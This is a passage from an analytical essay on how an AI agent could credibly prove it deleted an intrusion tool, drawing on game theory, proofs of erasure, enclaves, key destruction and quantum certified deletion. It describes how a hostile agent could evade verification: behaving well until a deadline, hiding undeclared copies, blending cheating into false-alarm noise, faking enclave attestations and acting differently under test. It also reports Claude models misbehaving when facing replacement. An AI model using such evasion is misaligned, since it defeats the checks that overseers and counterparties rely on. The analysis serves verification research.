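If B agrees, A does best by breaking in. B can foresee this, so it declines and A gets nothing. A is better off without the bottom row. It can then only keep to the deal, so B agrees and A earns $80,000.

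Several players can disarm together, and each can check afterward whether the others used a forbidden action. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* examines when disarmament gives a safe Pareto improvement, a change that is sure to leave every player at least as well off. In games with many actions, deciding whether such a disarmament exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

The argument assumes that a removed action stays removed, and the harder problem with software is that it may not. If A has a backup, it can put the bottom row back as soon as B agrees. Without a backup, the row returns after 21 days. In a seven-day exchange, the players stay in the smaller game, without that row, throughout. In a 30-day exchange, the original game resumes on day 22, so a hostile A would behave perfectly for three weeks and then break in. B could find out what had happened by checking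 afterward, but by then it would have lost $1,000,000.

### Successors

The same difficulty arises between states. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call one option a foreclosure guarantee, an action taken now that makes a later attack very difficult or impossible. The United States might guarantee that its AI systems lack certain capabilities, such as the ability to carry out devastating cyberattacks, or that the systems would refuse to use those capabilities even if their operators asked.

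It is hard to guarantee that a model will refuse, because users often find ways around refusals and anyone with the weights can train them away with little compute. It is also hard to guarantee that a model lacks dangerous skills. These tend to appear as a by-product of general progress, as hacking did in Moonshot's model, so developers would have to keep removing them. Rivals would also need to know that no secret system existed, which is harder than inspecting a known one.

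A perfect guarantee about one AI system may not cover its successor. AI systems already help develop their successors, so a system that cannot attack anyone might help build one that can. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to work on a successor unless it carried the same guarantee, but they doubt that anyone could make this reliable over many generations. A mechanism that did work would also be dangerous, because it could permanently lock in bad goals that developers need to be able to correct.

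If A deletes its intrusion tool but remains a skilled programmer, it can write another. B should therefore base its estimate of restoration time on A's remaining abilities and on any better model that A's owner might switch to during the exchange.

Time limits also help here. Patell and Guest point out that rivals who expect to catch up or gain some other advantage may only need a guarantee to last until then. But their exposure period would probably last years, and AI systems go through several generations in that time.

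### Backups that exist by policy

For some models, the developer has promised to keep a backup, so the counterpart doesn't have to wonder whether one exists. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its models after it retires them. The pledge, as quoted in Häggström's *On model weight preservation*, covers every publicly released model, and every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic repeated the commitment in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, which describes that model's retirement in January 2026.

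Anthropic has reasons for this policy that are unrelated to bargaining. In tests, some Claude models were inclined to misbehave when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The company also mentions the interests of users and researchers, and possibly of the models themselves. But by making retirement less final, the policy also makes it a weaker sacrifice. If A ran on such a model and offered to have its weights deleted, either the developer would have to break a public promise or a copy would survive. A might have no access to that copy, but the developer would, and B would have to consider whether the developer could gain from a betrayal.

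The pledge covers the weights but not tools an agent has written for itself, so A could still offer to delete its intrusion tool. The pledge may also need exceptions. Häggström argues that if a model had dangerous abilities, such as skill at building biological weapons, keeping its weights might be reckless because outsiders could steal them or the model could copy itself out. He thinks Anthropic should not honor its commitment in that case. A developer that wanted to offer a model's deletion as a sacrifice would also have to exempt that model from the pledge for the offer to be credible.

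## What can be proved about a deletion after the fact

A can restore its tool in seconds if it kept a copy and in 21 days if it didn't, so an honest A would like to prove that no copy exists. It cannot prove this for ordinary digital data. *Proving Erasure* (Coiteux-Roy and Wolf, 2019) points out that nobody can detect the copying of classical (non-quantum) information, so a server cannot prove that it kept no secret backup.

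Suppose an honest A deletes the tool and then does whatever B asks, including answering questions, handing over its logs and opening its disk for inspection. A hostile A first copies the tool to a memory stick and then does exactly the same. Copying leaves the original unchanged, so after the deletion the two machines hold the same contents and give the same answers. The copying may have left an entry in a log, but A controls the log and can remove it. The hostile A therefore passes any test with the same probability as the honest A. B's expected loss is $100,000, the same as with a mere promise.

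The argument holds only if A had a chance to copy the tool and B's evidence comes only from what A shows it later. If an outsider had controlled the machine since before the tool existed, A might never have had that chance. Protected hardware, destroyed keys and quantum encodings are all meant to keep A from having it. The argument also applies only to data that A held. If the tool was a service on another company's computers, that company can confirm that it closed A's account.

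Even when both conditions hold, B can still catch A in a lie if a copy turns up, and can establish that one particular device no longer holds the tool.

### Proofs of erasure

A device can demonstrate that it has overwritten its memory by a protocol called a proof of erasure. Engineers designed these protocols for cheap connected devices such as sensors, which may carry malicious software that the owner wants to remove before installing an update. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, distinguish them from tools that make old data unrecoverable even in a forensic laboratory. A proof of erasure shows only that the device filled its memory with something else. A simple version has four steps:

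1. The verifier generates fresh random data, as much as the device's memory can hold, and sends it over.
2. The device stores the data, which overwrites everything else.
3. The verifier picks blocks of memory at random and asks what they contain.
4. The verifier compares each answer with its own record and checks how long the answer took.

The device can't compress random data, and it can't have prepared for data that didn't exist until the test began. Anything it keeps therefore takes the place of random data it should have stored.

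The smaller A's tool is relative to the machine's memory, the more random questions B needs to detect it. If the tool takes up 10 megabytes on a machine with one gigabyte of memory, keeping it leaves A without 1% of the random data, and 300 random questions will detect the missing data about 95% of the time. On a machine with 1,000 gigabytes, the same tool takes up 0.001% of the memory, and B would need about 300,000 questions for the same chance of detection.

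Perito and Tsudik, who proposed the first protocol of this kind, had the device compute a checksum over all the random data instead. The checksum comes out wrong if even a small part of the data is missing. But the device could keep the tool by sending the random data to a second computer and passing on the checksum which that computer works out. To prevent this, Perito and Tsudik isolated the device by jamming the radio signals of everything else nearby. Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, objects that attackers can get around jamming and that it may be illegal on some frequencies. A metal enclosure that blocks radio waves would also work but is cumbersome.

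The verifier can time the device's answers instead of isolating it from helpers. Trujillo-Rasua proved that no protocol is safe if the helper can be as close to the verifier as the device is, but that a safe one exists for any minimum distance above zero. Bursuc and colleagues built three protocols that split the test into many short rounds and reject any answer that arrives after a time limit. A device that has to get help from a distant helper misses the limit. Light travels about 300 meters in a microsecond, so a helper 150 meters away adds at least a microsecond to every answer. B has to place its timer near A's machine because internet delays vary by milliseconds, which would hide a detour to a much more distant helper.

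Sending enough random data to fill a large memory is slow, so in another of the three protocols the verifier sends only a short seed. The device uses it to compute and store a long list of values that depend on one another. If the device deleted some of them to make room, it would have to recompute them when the verifier asked, and it would answer too late. Bursuc and colleagues proved that this protocol erases all but a small part of the memory, whereas the proof for one earlier design covered only 1/32 of it. They still assume that the verifier knows which device it is talking to, for instance because someone is looking at it.

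The proof covers only the device tested. A could put the tool on a memory stick on Monday, overwrite its server on Tuesday while answering every question correctly and on time, and copy the tool back on Wednesday. The proof also covers only the period of the test, because the device can discard the random data afterward. B can use such a test to clean the machine where the exchange will take place, as long as B also controls what enters that machine for the next seven days.

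### Memory challenges in a data center

The same technique might work on the much larger computers that run AI models. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how rival states could check each other's AI data centers under a treaty. Most of the evidence would come from devices that record digital fingerprints of network traffic. Inspectors could optionally add memory challenges, which are timed questions about the contents of a machine's memory. They would wipe a machine by filling its memory and disks with random data, which they would then sample.

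An answer takes longer if the data is somewhere else:

| Where the data is | Approximate time to read it |
|---|---|
| The challenged server's own memory | 70 to 200 nanoseconds |
| Another server's memory, over a fast direct link | 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds |
| One of the fastest solid-state drives | 3,000 to 6,000 nanoseconds |

On a carefully tuned connection, timing varies randomly by tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds, and fetching data from another server should add a delay about ten times larger than that. A server could avoid the delay by fetching the right data before the question arrives, but not if the questions are unpredictable and its memory is already full.

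Cankaya knows of no experiment that has distinguished one server's memory from another's by timing answers over a network. Until someone does this, inspectors may have to disconnect the servers from one another during the test. Filling the working memory of a large group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours. Flash drives may also have spare capacity that the test cannot overwrite. What a cheater could do with that capacity is an open question, though a 10-megabyte tool would need little of it.

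The timing means little unless the inspectors know what is connected to what. In Cankaya's design, the inspectors continuously monitor who enters the building, which devices they touch, the cabling of the inspectors' own equipment, the outer perimeter, and any suspicious radio or sound signals. They also inspect samples of seals and simple optical parts. They never trust a chip made by the other side, even after examining it. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the distribution of impurities in the silicon, which is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

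Cankaya hopes to keep the cost below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. Two governments could pay that, but for A and B, a week of guards and specialized probes could cost much of the $80,000 the exchange is worth to A.

### Copies that nobody declared

A reader of Cankaya's draft objected that a government could build data centers the other side doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed, and replied that the design doesn't address this problem and that the solution is probably more political than technical.

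B has the same problem with A's tool. It is fairly easy to show that a given server doesn't hold the tool, and harder but possible to show this for every machine A has declared. But B cares about the claim that no undeclared copy exists on any device A has ever been able to reach, including devices B has never heard of. A 10-megabyte file fits on a phone or in a rented storage account, and takes about a second to send there. B can disprove the claim by finding a copy, but it can never be sure it has looked everywhere.

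Even a flawless inspection of the declared machines may therefore be worth little. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that a hostile A would leave its only spare copy on a declared machine and a 90% chance that it would leave it somewhere else. Wiping every declared machine lowers B's expected loss from $100,000 to $90,000. If A knows the wipe is coming, it moves the copy first, and the expected loss stays at $100,000.

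B has a somewhat better chance of detecting a hidden copy if A gives up a large model instead of a small tool. The file is still easy to hide, since a trillion parameters at one byte each fit on a portable drive. But running the model takes expensive processors and a lot of electricity, which B may be able to detect. This helps only if A can't rent the processors from a company that doesn't ask what they are for.

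### When deletion fails without any cheating

An agent may keep a copy on purpose, but an honest agent may also keep one without knowing it, because deleting the visible record doesn't always delete the information.

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested this on five commercial assistants that remember users between conversations. They invented two people, each with about 83 personal details unusual enough that the assistants would be unlikely to guess them. They mentioned the details in ordinary conversations, deleted both the chat history and the saved memories, waited 48 hours, and then asked about the details in several ways. All five assistants still disclosed some of them. The average share of answers that disclosed a detail was 2.1% for Claude, 3.7% for Gemini, 10.4% for Copilot, 15.4% for Replika and 17.8% for ChatGPT. The study used only free accounts, and some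 of the data might have disappeared later, but two days is a large part of a seven-day exchange.

The lists of saved memories the assistants show users were also incomplete. In a version of the test that deleted only the chat history, asking specific questions revealed more than the lists did, and the difference averaged 21% of all the details. The answers also depended on the wording. When asked directly, Copilot replied that it had no birth date stored, but it then gave the date in response to a less direct prompt. If B questions A about the deleted tool and A appears to know nothing, A may still reveal something when B words the question differently.

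An assistant can also stop repeating information that still affects its memory. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, modified Google's open model Gemma 3 so that software could find the parts of its working memory that came from one exchange and exclude them. Ramesh then asked 18 questions about deleted records, 200 times each. When the model had only been told to forget the records, it gave the exact answer to each question at least once. After the software excluded the records from its working memory, it did so for three questions, the same three it could guess when it had never stored the records.

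By that measure the deletion worked. But Ramesh also used the probabilities the model gave to the words of each deleted answer to tell the edited memory from one that had never held the record. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this test scored between 0.53 and 0.73 on each of 16 records. One likely cause of the difference is that later parts of the memory formed while the record was still there and absorbed some of its influence. In a small test on longer conversations, the edited model was less likely to give the deleted answer than a model that had never seen it, so an unusually low probability can also reveal a deletion.

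To make the comparison, B needs a version of A whose memory never held the record, and B doesn't have one. The edit also doesn't change outside logs or anything the assistant wrote later that repeats the deleted material. If A once summarized its notes on the intrusion tool for a colleague, that summary remains after the notes are deleted.

### What the agent arranged beforehand

Leskelä's objection would remain even if B could read and understand A's entire memory. It would be costly to make sure that A had not changed something in its surroundings beforehand. A could, for example, pay a contractor to send it a file on the third day of the exchange, schedule a program on a rented computer, or leave instructions where it will come across them during its normal work. It could then delete its memory of the arrangement. During the inspection, A would sincerely expect to keep to the deal and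 B would find no hostile plan, but the file would still arrive on the third day.

The objection has less force when A has had few chances to act, because B has less to check. If A has run for an hour on a machine that recorded all its outgoing traffic, B can read the record. If A has spent a year sending email and renting servers, B would have to reconstruct that year. Leskelä expects inspectors to judge an agent's honesty partly by its origins and history, and by small inconsistencies it failed to cover up. An agent more capable than its inspector in some area could exploit the inspector's blind spots there.

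### How reliable the check must be

Every check is sometimes wrong, so B has to decide how much error it can tolerate. A result in game theory seems to imply that it can tolerate none. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studied a player who commits to a move before the other player acts, and found that the advantage of committing disappears if the other player has even a slight chance of misreading the move.

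Suppose a hostile A can't restore the tool during the exchange. If it deletes the tool, it loses $9,200 and earns $80,000 from the deal, a net gain of $70,800. If B's check is wrong 1% of the time and B is certain that A will delete the tool, B has to treat any report that the tool still exists as an error and go ahead with the exchange. But then A would do better to keep the tool and earn $300,000, so B can't be certain that A will delete it. If neither player randomizes, the only equilibrium is for A to keep the tool and B to decline.

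Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on players not randomizing. If they can, Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, whose outcome is close to that of perfect observation when errors are rare. Suppose B also gains $80,000 from an honest exchange with A. In this equilibrium, A keeps the tool about once in 1,240 times, and B agrees after every good report and about 23% of bad ones. B can reasonably agree after a bad report because 93% of bad reports are false alarms. A earns about $70,200 on average, only $600 less than with a perfect check.

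The two equilibria make opposite predictions. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested them on students playing for money. With a 1% error rate, 19 of 20 first movers committed themselves in the fifth and last round. With a 10% error rate, 7 of 20 did so in the first round and 14 in the fifth. The second movers mostly believed the report, and the first movers learned that commitment paid.

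Later theoretical work also supports the reply. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found that in almost all games, including those with many players, small errors in observation leave at least one outcome of perfect observation approximately unchanged. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) found that contests in which the observer can pay for a more accurate view have an equilibrium in which commitment keeps its full value.

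B can therefore accept a check that is occasionally wrong. But if A can hide a copy, the check will report a deletion almost every time, whether or not A has kept the tool. To judge how good a check has to be, Cankaya uses a rule from cryptography that cheating is unprofitable when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If A's only penalty for being caught is losing the deal, B has to catch a kept copy at least 76% of the time. Below that, a hostile A earns more on average by keeping the tool than the $70,800 it would get by deleting it. If the copy is on a memory stick that B doesn't know about, B's chance of catching it is close to zero.

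False alarms make the standard harder to meet. A mismatch might come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, and Cankaya worries that a cheater could pass off real evidence as a malfunction. Another reader of the draft added that a cheater could stay within the normal range of errors until the inspectors got used to ignoring them. Suppose B's check catches 90% of kept copies, but after many false alarms B dismisses half of all reported mismatches. B then stops only 45% of cheaters, and a hostile A that keeps its tool can expect to earn $165,000.

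## Preventing copies before the sacrifice is made

A kept its tool in ordinary storage, where it could copy the tool at any time, so B can't rule out a copy on a memory stick. A deletion is more credible if A has never been able to copy the tool, which requires confining the tool from the moment it is created. Locking up A's existing tool today would prove little, since A may already have copied it.

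Confinement therefore suits things that don't exist yet. A could develop a new tool in a sealed environment, or A and B could generate a new key together. B could also share its data in a form that A can use but not keep, so A has no passwords to misuse after the seven days.

Confinement does not stop A from rebuilding the tool from notes, so deleting the original protects B for at most 21 days, even if the original was perfectly confined.

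### Enclaves and committed forgetting

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not meant to read or alter. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program the enclave is running. To do this, it computes a short fingerprint of the program as it loads and signs that fingerprint with a key the chipmaker vouches for. B can compute the fingerprint of a program it has read and check that it matches the signed one.

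A could set up an enclave running a program whose code B has read. An AI system inside the enclave writes the intrusion tool and runs it for paying clients, and the program has no command for exporting the tool. When A gives the order, the program erases the tool and signs a statement that it has done so. B then has reason to believe that no copy exists, because A never had the file.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies what agents could gain from this kind of credible forgetting. Game theorists usually assume perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. Schlegel and Sun add an imaginary pill, X, which a player can take once during the game.

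Information sets represent a player's knowledge, and each set is a group of situations that the player can't tell apart. Taking the pill X merges some of these sets, and the player can't separate them later. The player remembers taking the pill, the other players see this, and the pill has no direct effect on anyone's payoff.

One of their applications is the sale of information. A buyer wants to see information before paying for it but, after seeing it, no longer needs to pay. This is Arrow's information paradox, named after the economist Kenneth Arrow. If sellers hide the information instead, buyers offer only a price based on average quality, so sellers with valuable information leave the market. The average quality then falls until only worthless information is for sale.

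In Schlegel and Sun's example, there are four possible secrets. Two of them tell the buyer which of two actions to take. The other two don't affect the buyer's decision but matter to a third party. Suppose A offers such a secret to B for $30,000. If it bears on B's decision, it is worth $50,000 to B. If not, B's only use for it would be to sell it to another company for $25,000. The sale has four steps:

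1. B pays $30,000 to an intermediary.
2. B reads the secret.
3. If B keeps the secret, the intermediary passes the money to A.
4. If B declines, it takes the pill, and the intermediary then returns the money.

If the secret is useful to B, B gains $20,000 by keeping it and nothing by declining, so B pays. If the secret is useless to B, B would lose $5,000 by keeping and reselling it, so B declines, and A can still sell the secret to the other company. Without the pill, B would always decline, take its money back, and then use or resell the secret. A would foresee this and show B nothing.

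After declining, B can still infer that the secret was one of the two it had no use for, but not which one. The buyer can also require the seller to take the pill, so that the seller can't sell the same information again. This is close to what B wants from A's deletion.

For software, an enclave can serve the same purpose as the pill. An instance of B reads the secret inside the enclave, and only its decision comes out. The output has to be narrow, because if the instance could also send out a page of comments, it could hide the secret in them.

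### Trusting the chip and its host

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclave technology for servers, lists AMD itself and whoever physically hosts the machine among the parties that users have to trust. In a cloud data center, one company usually owns the hardware and runs the software that manages it. The technology protects users from that company's software, but they still have to trust the company not to tamper with the hardware. If A runs the enclave on its own server, B has to trust A not to tamper with the hardware. The server should therefore belong to someone who wouldn't gain from a break-in.

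Tampering with enclaves has become cheap. In 2025, researchers broke several enclave technologies by placing a device between a server's processor and its memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two of these attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which both extract secrets from protected memory. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the TEE.fail device costs less than $1,000. The device can also extract attestation keys, which would let someone run unprotected AI programs that appear protected. KU Leuven (2025), the university where some of the Battering RAM researchers work, warned that maintenance staff or a government could carry out that attack without leaving a trace.

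De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, went further with $159 worth of parts. Their device drops some writes to memory, so the processor keeps reading old data as if it were current. They used it to forge an attestation on Intel's technology, which let a machine running software of the attacker's choice pass as a trusted one. The attack is especially worrying for deletion, because an enclave that erases a key by overwriting it depends on the new data reaching memory. A dropped write could in principle leave the old key in place.

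The chipmakers answered the 2025 attacks by saying that their products were never meant to resist them. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. But AMD has sometimes done more than its stated scope requires. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 against a different attack that also needs physical access.

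*TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes, because they would require changes to the encryption engine inside the processor. It notes that machines in tightly guarded data centers are harder to attack this way. But guards can't stop every attack, and *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's technology that lets whoever controls the host system read protected memory or forge attestations.

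To see how good the guards would have to be, suppose A's tool has always been in an enclave at an independent data center. A hostile A gains $70,800 if it deletes the tool and $300,000 if it secretly keeps it, so it would pay a technician up to $229,200 for a few minutes alone with the server. B has to judge whether anyone with access would accept a bribe that large.

### Destroying a key instead of the data

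An owner who can't find every copy of a file can still make them all unreadable by destroying the encryption key, provided that every copy is encrypted. B then needs to know whether a copy of the key survives, rather than a copy of the tool. The key is perhaps 32 bytes, while the tool is 10 megabytes. This makes the key even easier to copy, since it fits on a slip of paper, so destroying it convinces B only if A could never read the key.

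The method also helps an honest agent whose deleted information survives in its own summaries and notes. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, November 2026) presents a scheme for this called LinEra. In the paper's example, Alice tells her assistant her new door code. The assistant mentions the code in a summary of the day, and a week later it writes a profile of Alice based on that summary. Deleting her original message would leave the code in both the summary and the profile.

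LinEra encrypts each memory under its own key, which it derives in part from the keys of everything the model saw when it wrote that memory. When Alice asks the assistant to forget her message, LinEra alters its master key so that it can no longer produce the message's key. Without that key, nobody can compute the keys to the summary or the profile that the model wrote after seeing the message. Those records and their old backups become unreadable, and the system doesn't need to find them.

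Ameur and colleagues tested the scheme on ten long conversations, with a 7-billion-parameter model writing the memories. They assumed an attacker who later obtains every file and all the current keys. The attacker recovered 70 of 71 forgotten secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each memory had an independent key, and none with LinEra.

The scheme also erases memories that had little to do with the forgotten message, because it counts everything in the model's input as a source. If users forget a random share *p* of their messages, a memory based on *f* messages survives with probability of about (1 − *p*)^*f*. When users forget 1% of their messages, a memory based on 100 messages has a 37% chance of surviving, and one based on four has a 96% chance. In the experiment, forgetting 1% destroyed 73% of the memories when the model summarized whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked from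 four messages at a time. An honest A that keeps broad summaries could lose most of its memory by giving up a few notes on the tool, and that loss might outweigh the value of the deal.

Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that no storage scheme can remove information that is already in the model's weights, repeated in other messages, or copied out before the request. B worries most about the last of these. LinEra protects against a thief who arrives after the deletion, but A has had the keys from the beginning. The master key would have to be in an enclave from the start to reassure B, and B would then depend on the enclave as well.

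### Keys that the doubter deletes

B need not rely on A's word if B holds one of the keys. *Bitcoin Covenants* (Swambo, Hommel and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to restrict where bitcoins can go. The owner signs a transaction that sends the coins to a permitted address, then deletes the signing key so nobody can sign a different transaction.

In this method, anyone who wants proof that a key is gone creates the key, signs the permitted transaction with it and deletes it personally. If moving the coins takes all *n* signatures, one honest deletion enforces the restriction. If it takes only *m* of them, *n* − *m* + 1 parties must delete their keys, so a three-out-of-five rule requires three deletions.

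Suppose A wants to show B that $50,000 in bitcoin can go only to a certain address. A and B each create a key, sign a single transaction sending the money to that address, and delete the key. A then moves the money to where spending it requires both keys. A may have lied about deleting its key, but B knows that it deleted its own before the money was moved.

B still has to trust its own equipment, which might have leaked the key before deleting it. Swambo and colleagues suggest signing on cheap devices from several manufacturers, then destroying them. They consider the method impractical between adversaries and most useful for organizations that guard their own funds. All the signers have to take part, ideally at about the same time.

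The digital currency Zcash used the same principle on a larger scale. Zcash lets people pay privately by attaching a cryptographic proof that shows a payment is valid without revealing the amount. Its original proof system relied on public parameters computed from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could have created counterfeit coins without detection.

In October 2016, six people in different places computed the parameters in a ceremony. Each generated one share of the secret, used it in a joint calculation and then destroyed it. A counterfeiter would have needed all six shares. If each participant had an independent 30% chance of keeping or leaking a share, the chance of all six doing so would be 0.3^6, or about 1 in 1,400. For a later version of the system, nearly 90 people contributed to the first stage of a new ceremony in 2017 and 2018.

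The assumption of independence is doubtful because participants who run the same software could all leak their shares through the same flaw. Zcash's most serious problem, however, was in the mathematics. In 2018, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash discovered that the published record of the 2016 ceremony contained values that should have been left out. Anyone who had them could counterfeit coins without knowing a single share, even if all six participants had been honest. The company took down the record, fixed the flaw later that year and announced it in 2019. It found no evidence of counterfeiting. In 2022, Zcash introduced a proof system that needs no secret parameters.

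A ceremony works for secrets that nobody ever needs in one piece. It doesn't suit A's tool, which runs only when it is whole and whose author has seen all of it. B's access keys are better suited to splitting. If opening B's systems requires both A's share and B's share, B can end A's access by deleting its own.

### Quantum certified deletion

Quantum states, unlike ordinary data, cannot in general be copied. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, used this to build an encryption scheme that lets a recipient prove it has given up the message. They compare this to returning a locked safe, which proves that you can't read what is inside if you never had the safe and its key at the same time. Returning a digital file wouldn't prove this, because you could keep a copy.

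In this scheme, the sender transmits a series of qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. Each qubit carries a random bit in one of two encodings, and the recipient doesn't know which. Measuring a qubit in the right encoding reveals its bit, while measuring it in the wrong one gives a random result and destroys the bit. The sender uses the bits in the first encoding to scramble the message and saves those in the second for checking.

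To delete the message, the recipient measures every qubit in the second encoding and sends back the results. This destroys the bits it would need to unscramble the message. The sender then compares the remaining bits, called check bits, with its own record. A recipient that measured everything in the first encoding to save the message would get each check bit right only half the time, so it would pass 100 checks about once in 10^30 attempts.

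The recipient is guaranteed to be unable to both prove deletion and recover the message, even if the key later becomes public. Broadbent and Islam suggest using this for a loan. Bob lends Alice money, and she gives him an encrypted check for the full amount plus 15% interest, with the key to follow on an agreed date. If Bob wants his money back early, he gives up the valuable check by deleting it and proves to Alice that he has done so.

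In *Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, Bartusek and Khurana (2022) extended the idea to many other kinds of encryption. Once the recipient has produced a valid certificate in their schemes, even unlimited computing power cannot recover the message. But such schemes needed many qubits for each bit of the message, in proportion to the security parameter, which sets how hard the encryption is to break and is often 128.

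In *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (October 2026), Chung, Huang and colleagues removed this overhead. For long messages, their most efficient construction needs only slightly more than one qubit per bit. A's 10-megabyte tool contains 80 million bits, so it would now take a little over 80 million qubits, compared with about 10 billion at 128 qubits per bit. The paper also shows how anyone, not only the sender, can check the certificate under a standard cryptographic assumption.

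None of this yet lets A prove that it has deleted a model's weights. The guarantee holds only if the recipient doesn't have the key until after the deletion. Broadbent and Islam note that someone who held the key and the qubits together could read the message and still produce a valid certificate. Running a model in the usual way requires readable weights in ordinary memory, and A can copy them from there.

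Cryptographers can also compute on data without decrypting it, and Bartusek and Khurana show how to combine this with certified deletion. But their guarantee requires the server to follow the protocol while it computes, and a hostile A might not. The server would also need a quantum computer far beyond current machines to run the whole model in encrypted form. A trillion parameters at one byte each would require at least 8 trillion qubits.

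The method could cover a tool that A has bought but not yet opened. A toolmaker could send A the tool in quantum form and promise to send the key on day eight. If A deletes the tool before then, B can check the certificate. B would have to trust the toolmaker, which still has the original, not to give A the key early or sell A another copy. A would also have to store millions of qubits for days, which nobody can do yet.

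### Showing the code instead

A different view is that software agents don't need sacrifices, because they can let each other read their code. In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. One such program cooperates only if the other is identical to it. Two copies of it will cooperate even in a game where each could gain by cheating.

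An honest A would much rather show B a program that keeps to the deal, which costs nothing, than delete the tool, which costs $9,200. A hostile A couldn't show its real program without revealing that it is hostile.

The agent could, however, show B an honest program and then use a different one for the exchange. B can't tell whether the program it inspected is the one that acts. Reading the code more carefully doesn't help, because the inspected program may really be honest.

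Attestation partly solves this problem. B reads the program, computes its fingerprint and deals only with an enclave that reports the same fingerprint. If the hardware is sound, A can't load a different program without changing the fingerprint. But B also needs to know that it is exchanging data with that enclave. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into a widely used way of connecting to enclaves. An attacker could let a client verify a genuine server and then divert its connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A could use such a diversion to show B one copy and send B's data to another.

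Even a genuine attestation over a secure connection shows only which code is running. *AMD SEV-SNP* notes that it does not prove the code is correct. B can read a short trading program line by line, but if A is a language model, the fingerprint covers billions of numbers whose effects B can't work out by reading them. B can test a copy of the model, but the model may behave differently if it detects the test.

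Showing the code also puts A at risk, because B could copy it or look for weaknesses to exploit. To avoid this, they can use committed forgetting, in which B's inspector reads A's code inside an enclave, reports only whether it is acceptable, and then loses everything it read.

The attestation also doesn't cover A's other instances, which may still have the intrusion tool. B can limit the risk by giving its access keys only to the attested enclave and ensuring that the program there can't pass them on. The other instances then gain nothing from the exchange that would help them break in. For a seven-day exchange, this may protect B better than having A delete the tool, because B doesn't have to find every copy of something A already had.

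The protection still depends on how much it would cost A to defeat the enclave. Suppose B is sure that the approved program is harmless and thinks that a hostile A has a 5% chance of faking the attestation. B's expected loss is 10% × 5% × $1,000,000, or $5,000, compared with $100,000 for a bare promise. If the enclave is on A's own server and vulnerable to an attack using $159 worth of parts, the chance of a successful fake could be close to 100%, and the expected loss would return to nearly $100,000.

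## Burned compute, money and waiting time

An enclave protects B only if B trusts the chip and whoever hosts it. B needs less trust if A gives up something it can't restore from a backup. Processor time is gone once A has used it, and so is money sent to an address from which nobody can spend it. B can check both remotely, but it is harder to find out how much of a sacrifice they were for A.

### The hash puzzle

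*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed that e-mail senders compute a "moderately hard, but not intractable" function for each message. The computation would be small enough that someone writing to a friend would hardly notice it, but it would add up over millions of messages. Engineers now call this proof of work.

The cryptographer Adam Back independently invented a similar scheme, Hashcash, in 1997. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits. The same text always gives the same string, but changing one character changes the whole string unpredictably. The sender takes the recipient's address and the time, adds a number, and hashes the result. If the string doesn't start with enough zeros, the sender tries another number.

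Each bit of the hash is as likely to be 0 as 1, so a single try gives *n* leading zeros with probability 1/2^*n*. The sender therefore needs 2^*n* tries on average, or about a million for 20 zeros. *What is proof-of-work?* (2018) explains that the recipient needs only one hash to check the answer.

The number of tries a sender needs depends heavily on luck. About one sender in ten finishes in less than a tenth of the average number of tries, and one in twenty needs more than three times the average. B can reduce this variation by setting 100 puzzles that are each a hundredth as hard. The total number of tries then typically differs from the average by about 10%.

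The address and the time in the puzzle keep A from showing the same work to 50 counterparts. B can get the same protection, and also prevent A from starting early, by putting a fresh random number in the puzzle.

### Coins that nobody can spend

In a proof of burn, the sender publicly destroys digital coins. Whoever holds a private key can spend the bitcoins at the address computed from it, but nobody can work backward from an address to a key. If the sender makes up an address without starting from a key, finding one that fits would take around 2^160 tries, far more than all the world's computers could manage. Coins sent there stay there, where everyone can see them. In January 2014, users of a new platform called Counterparty burned more than 2,100 bitcoins this way to obtain its currency.

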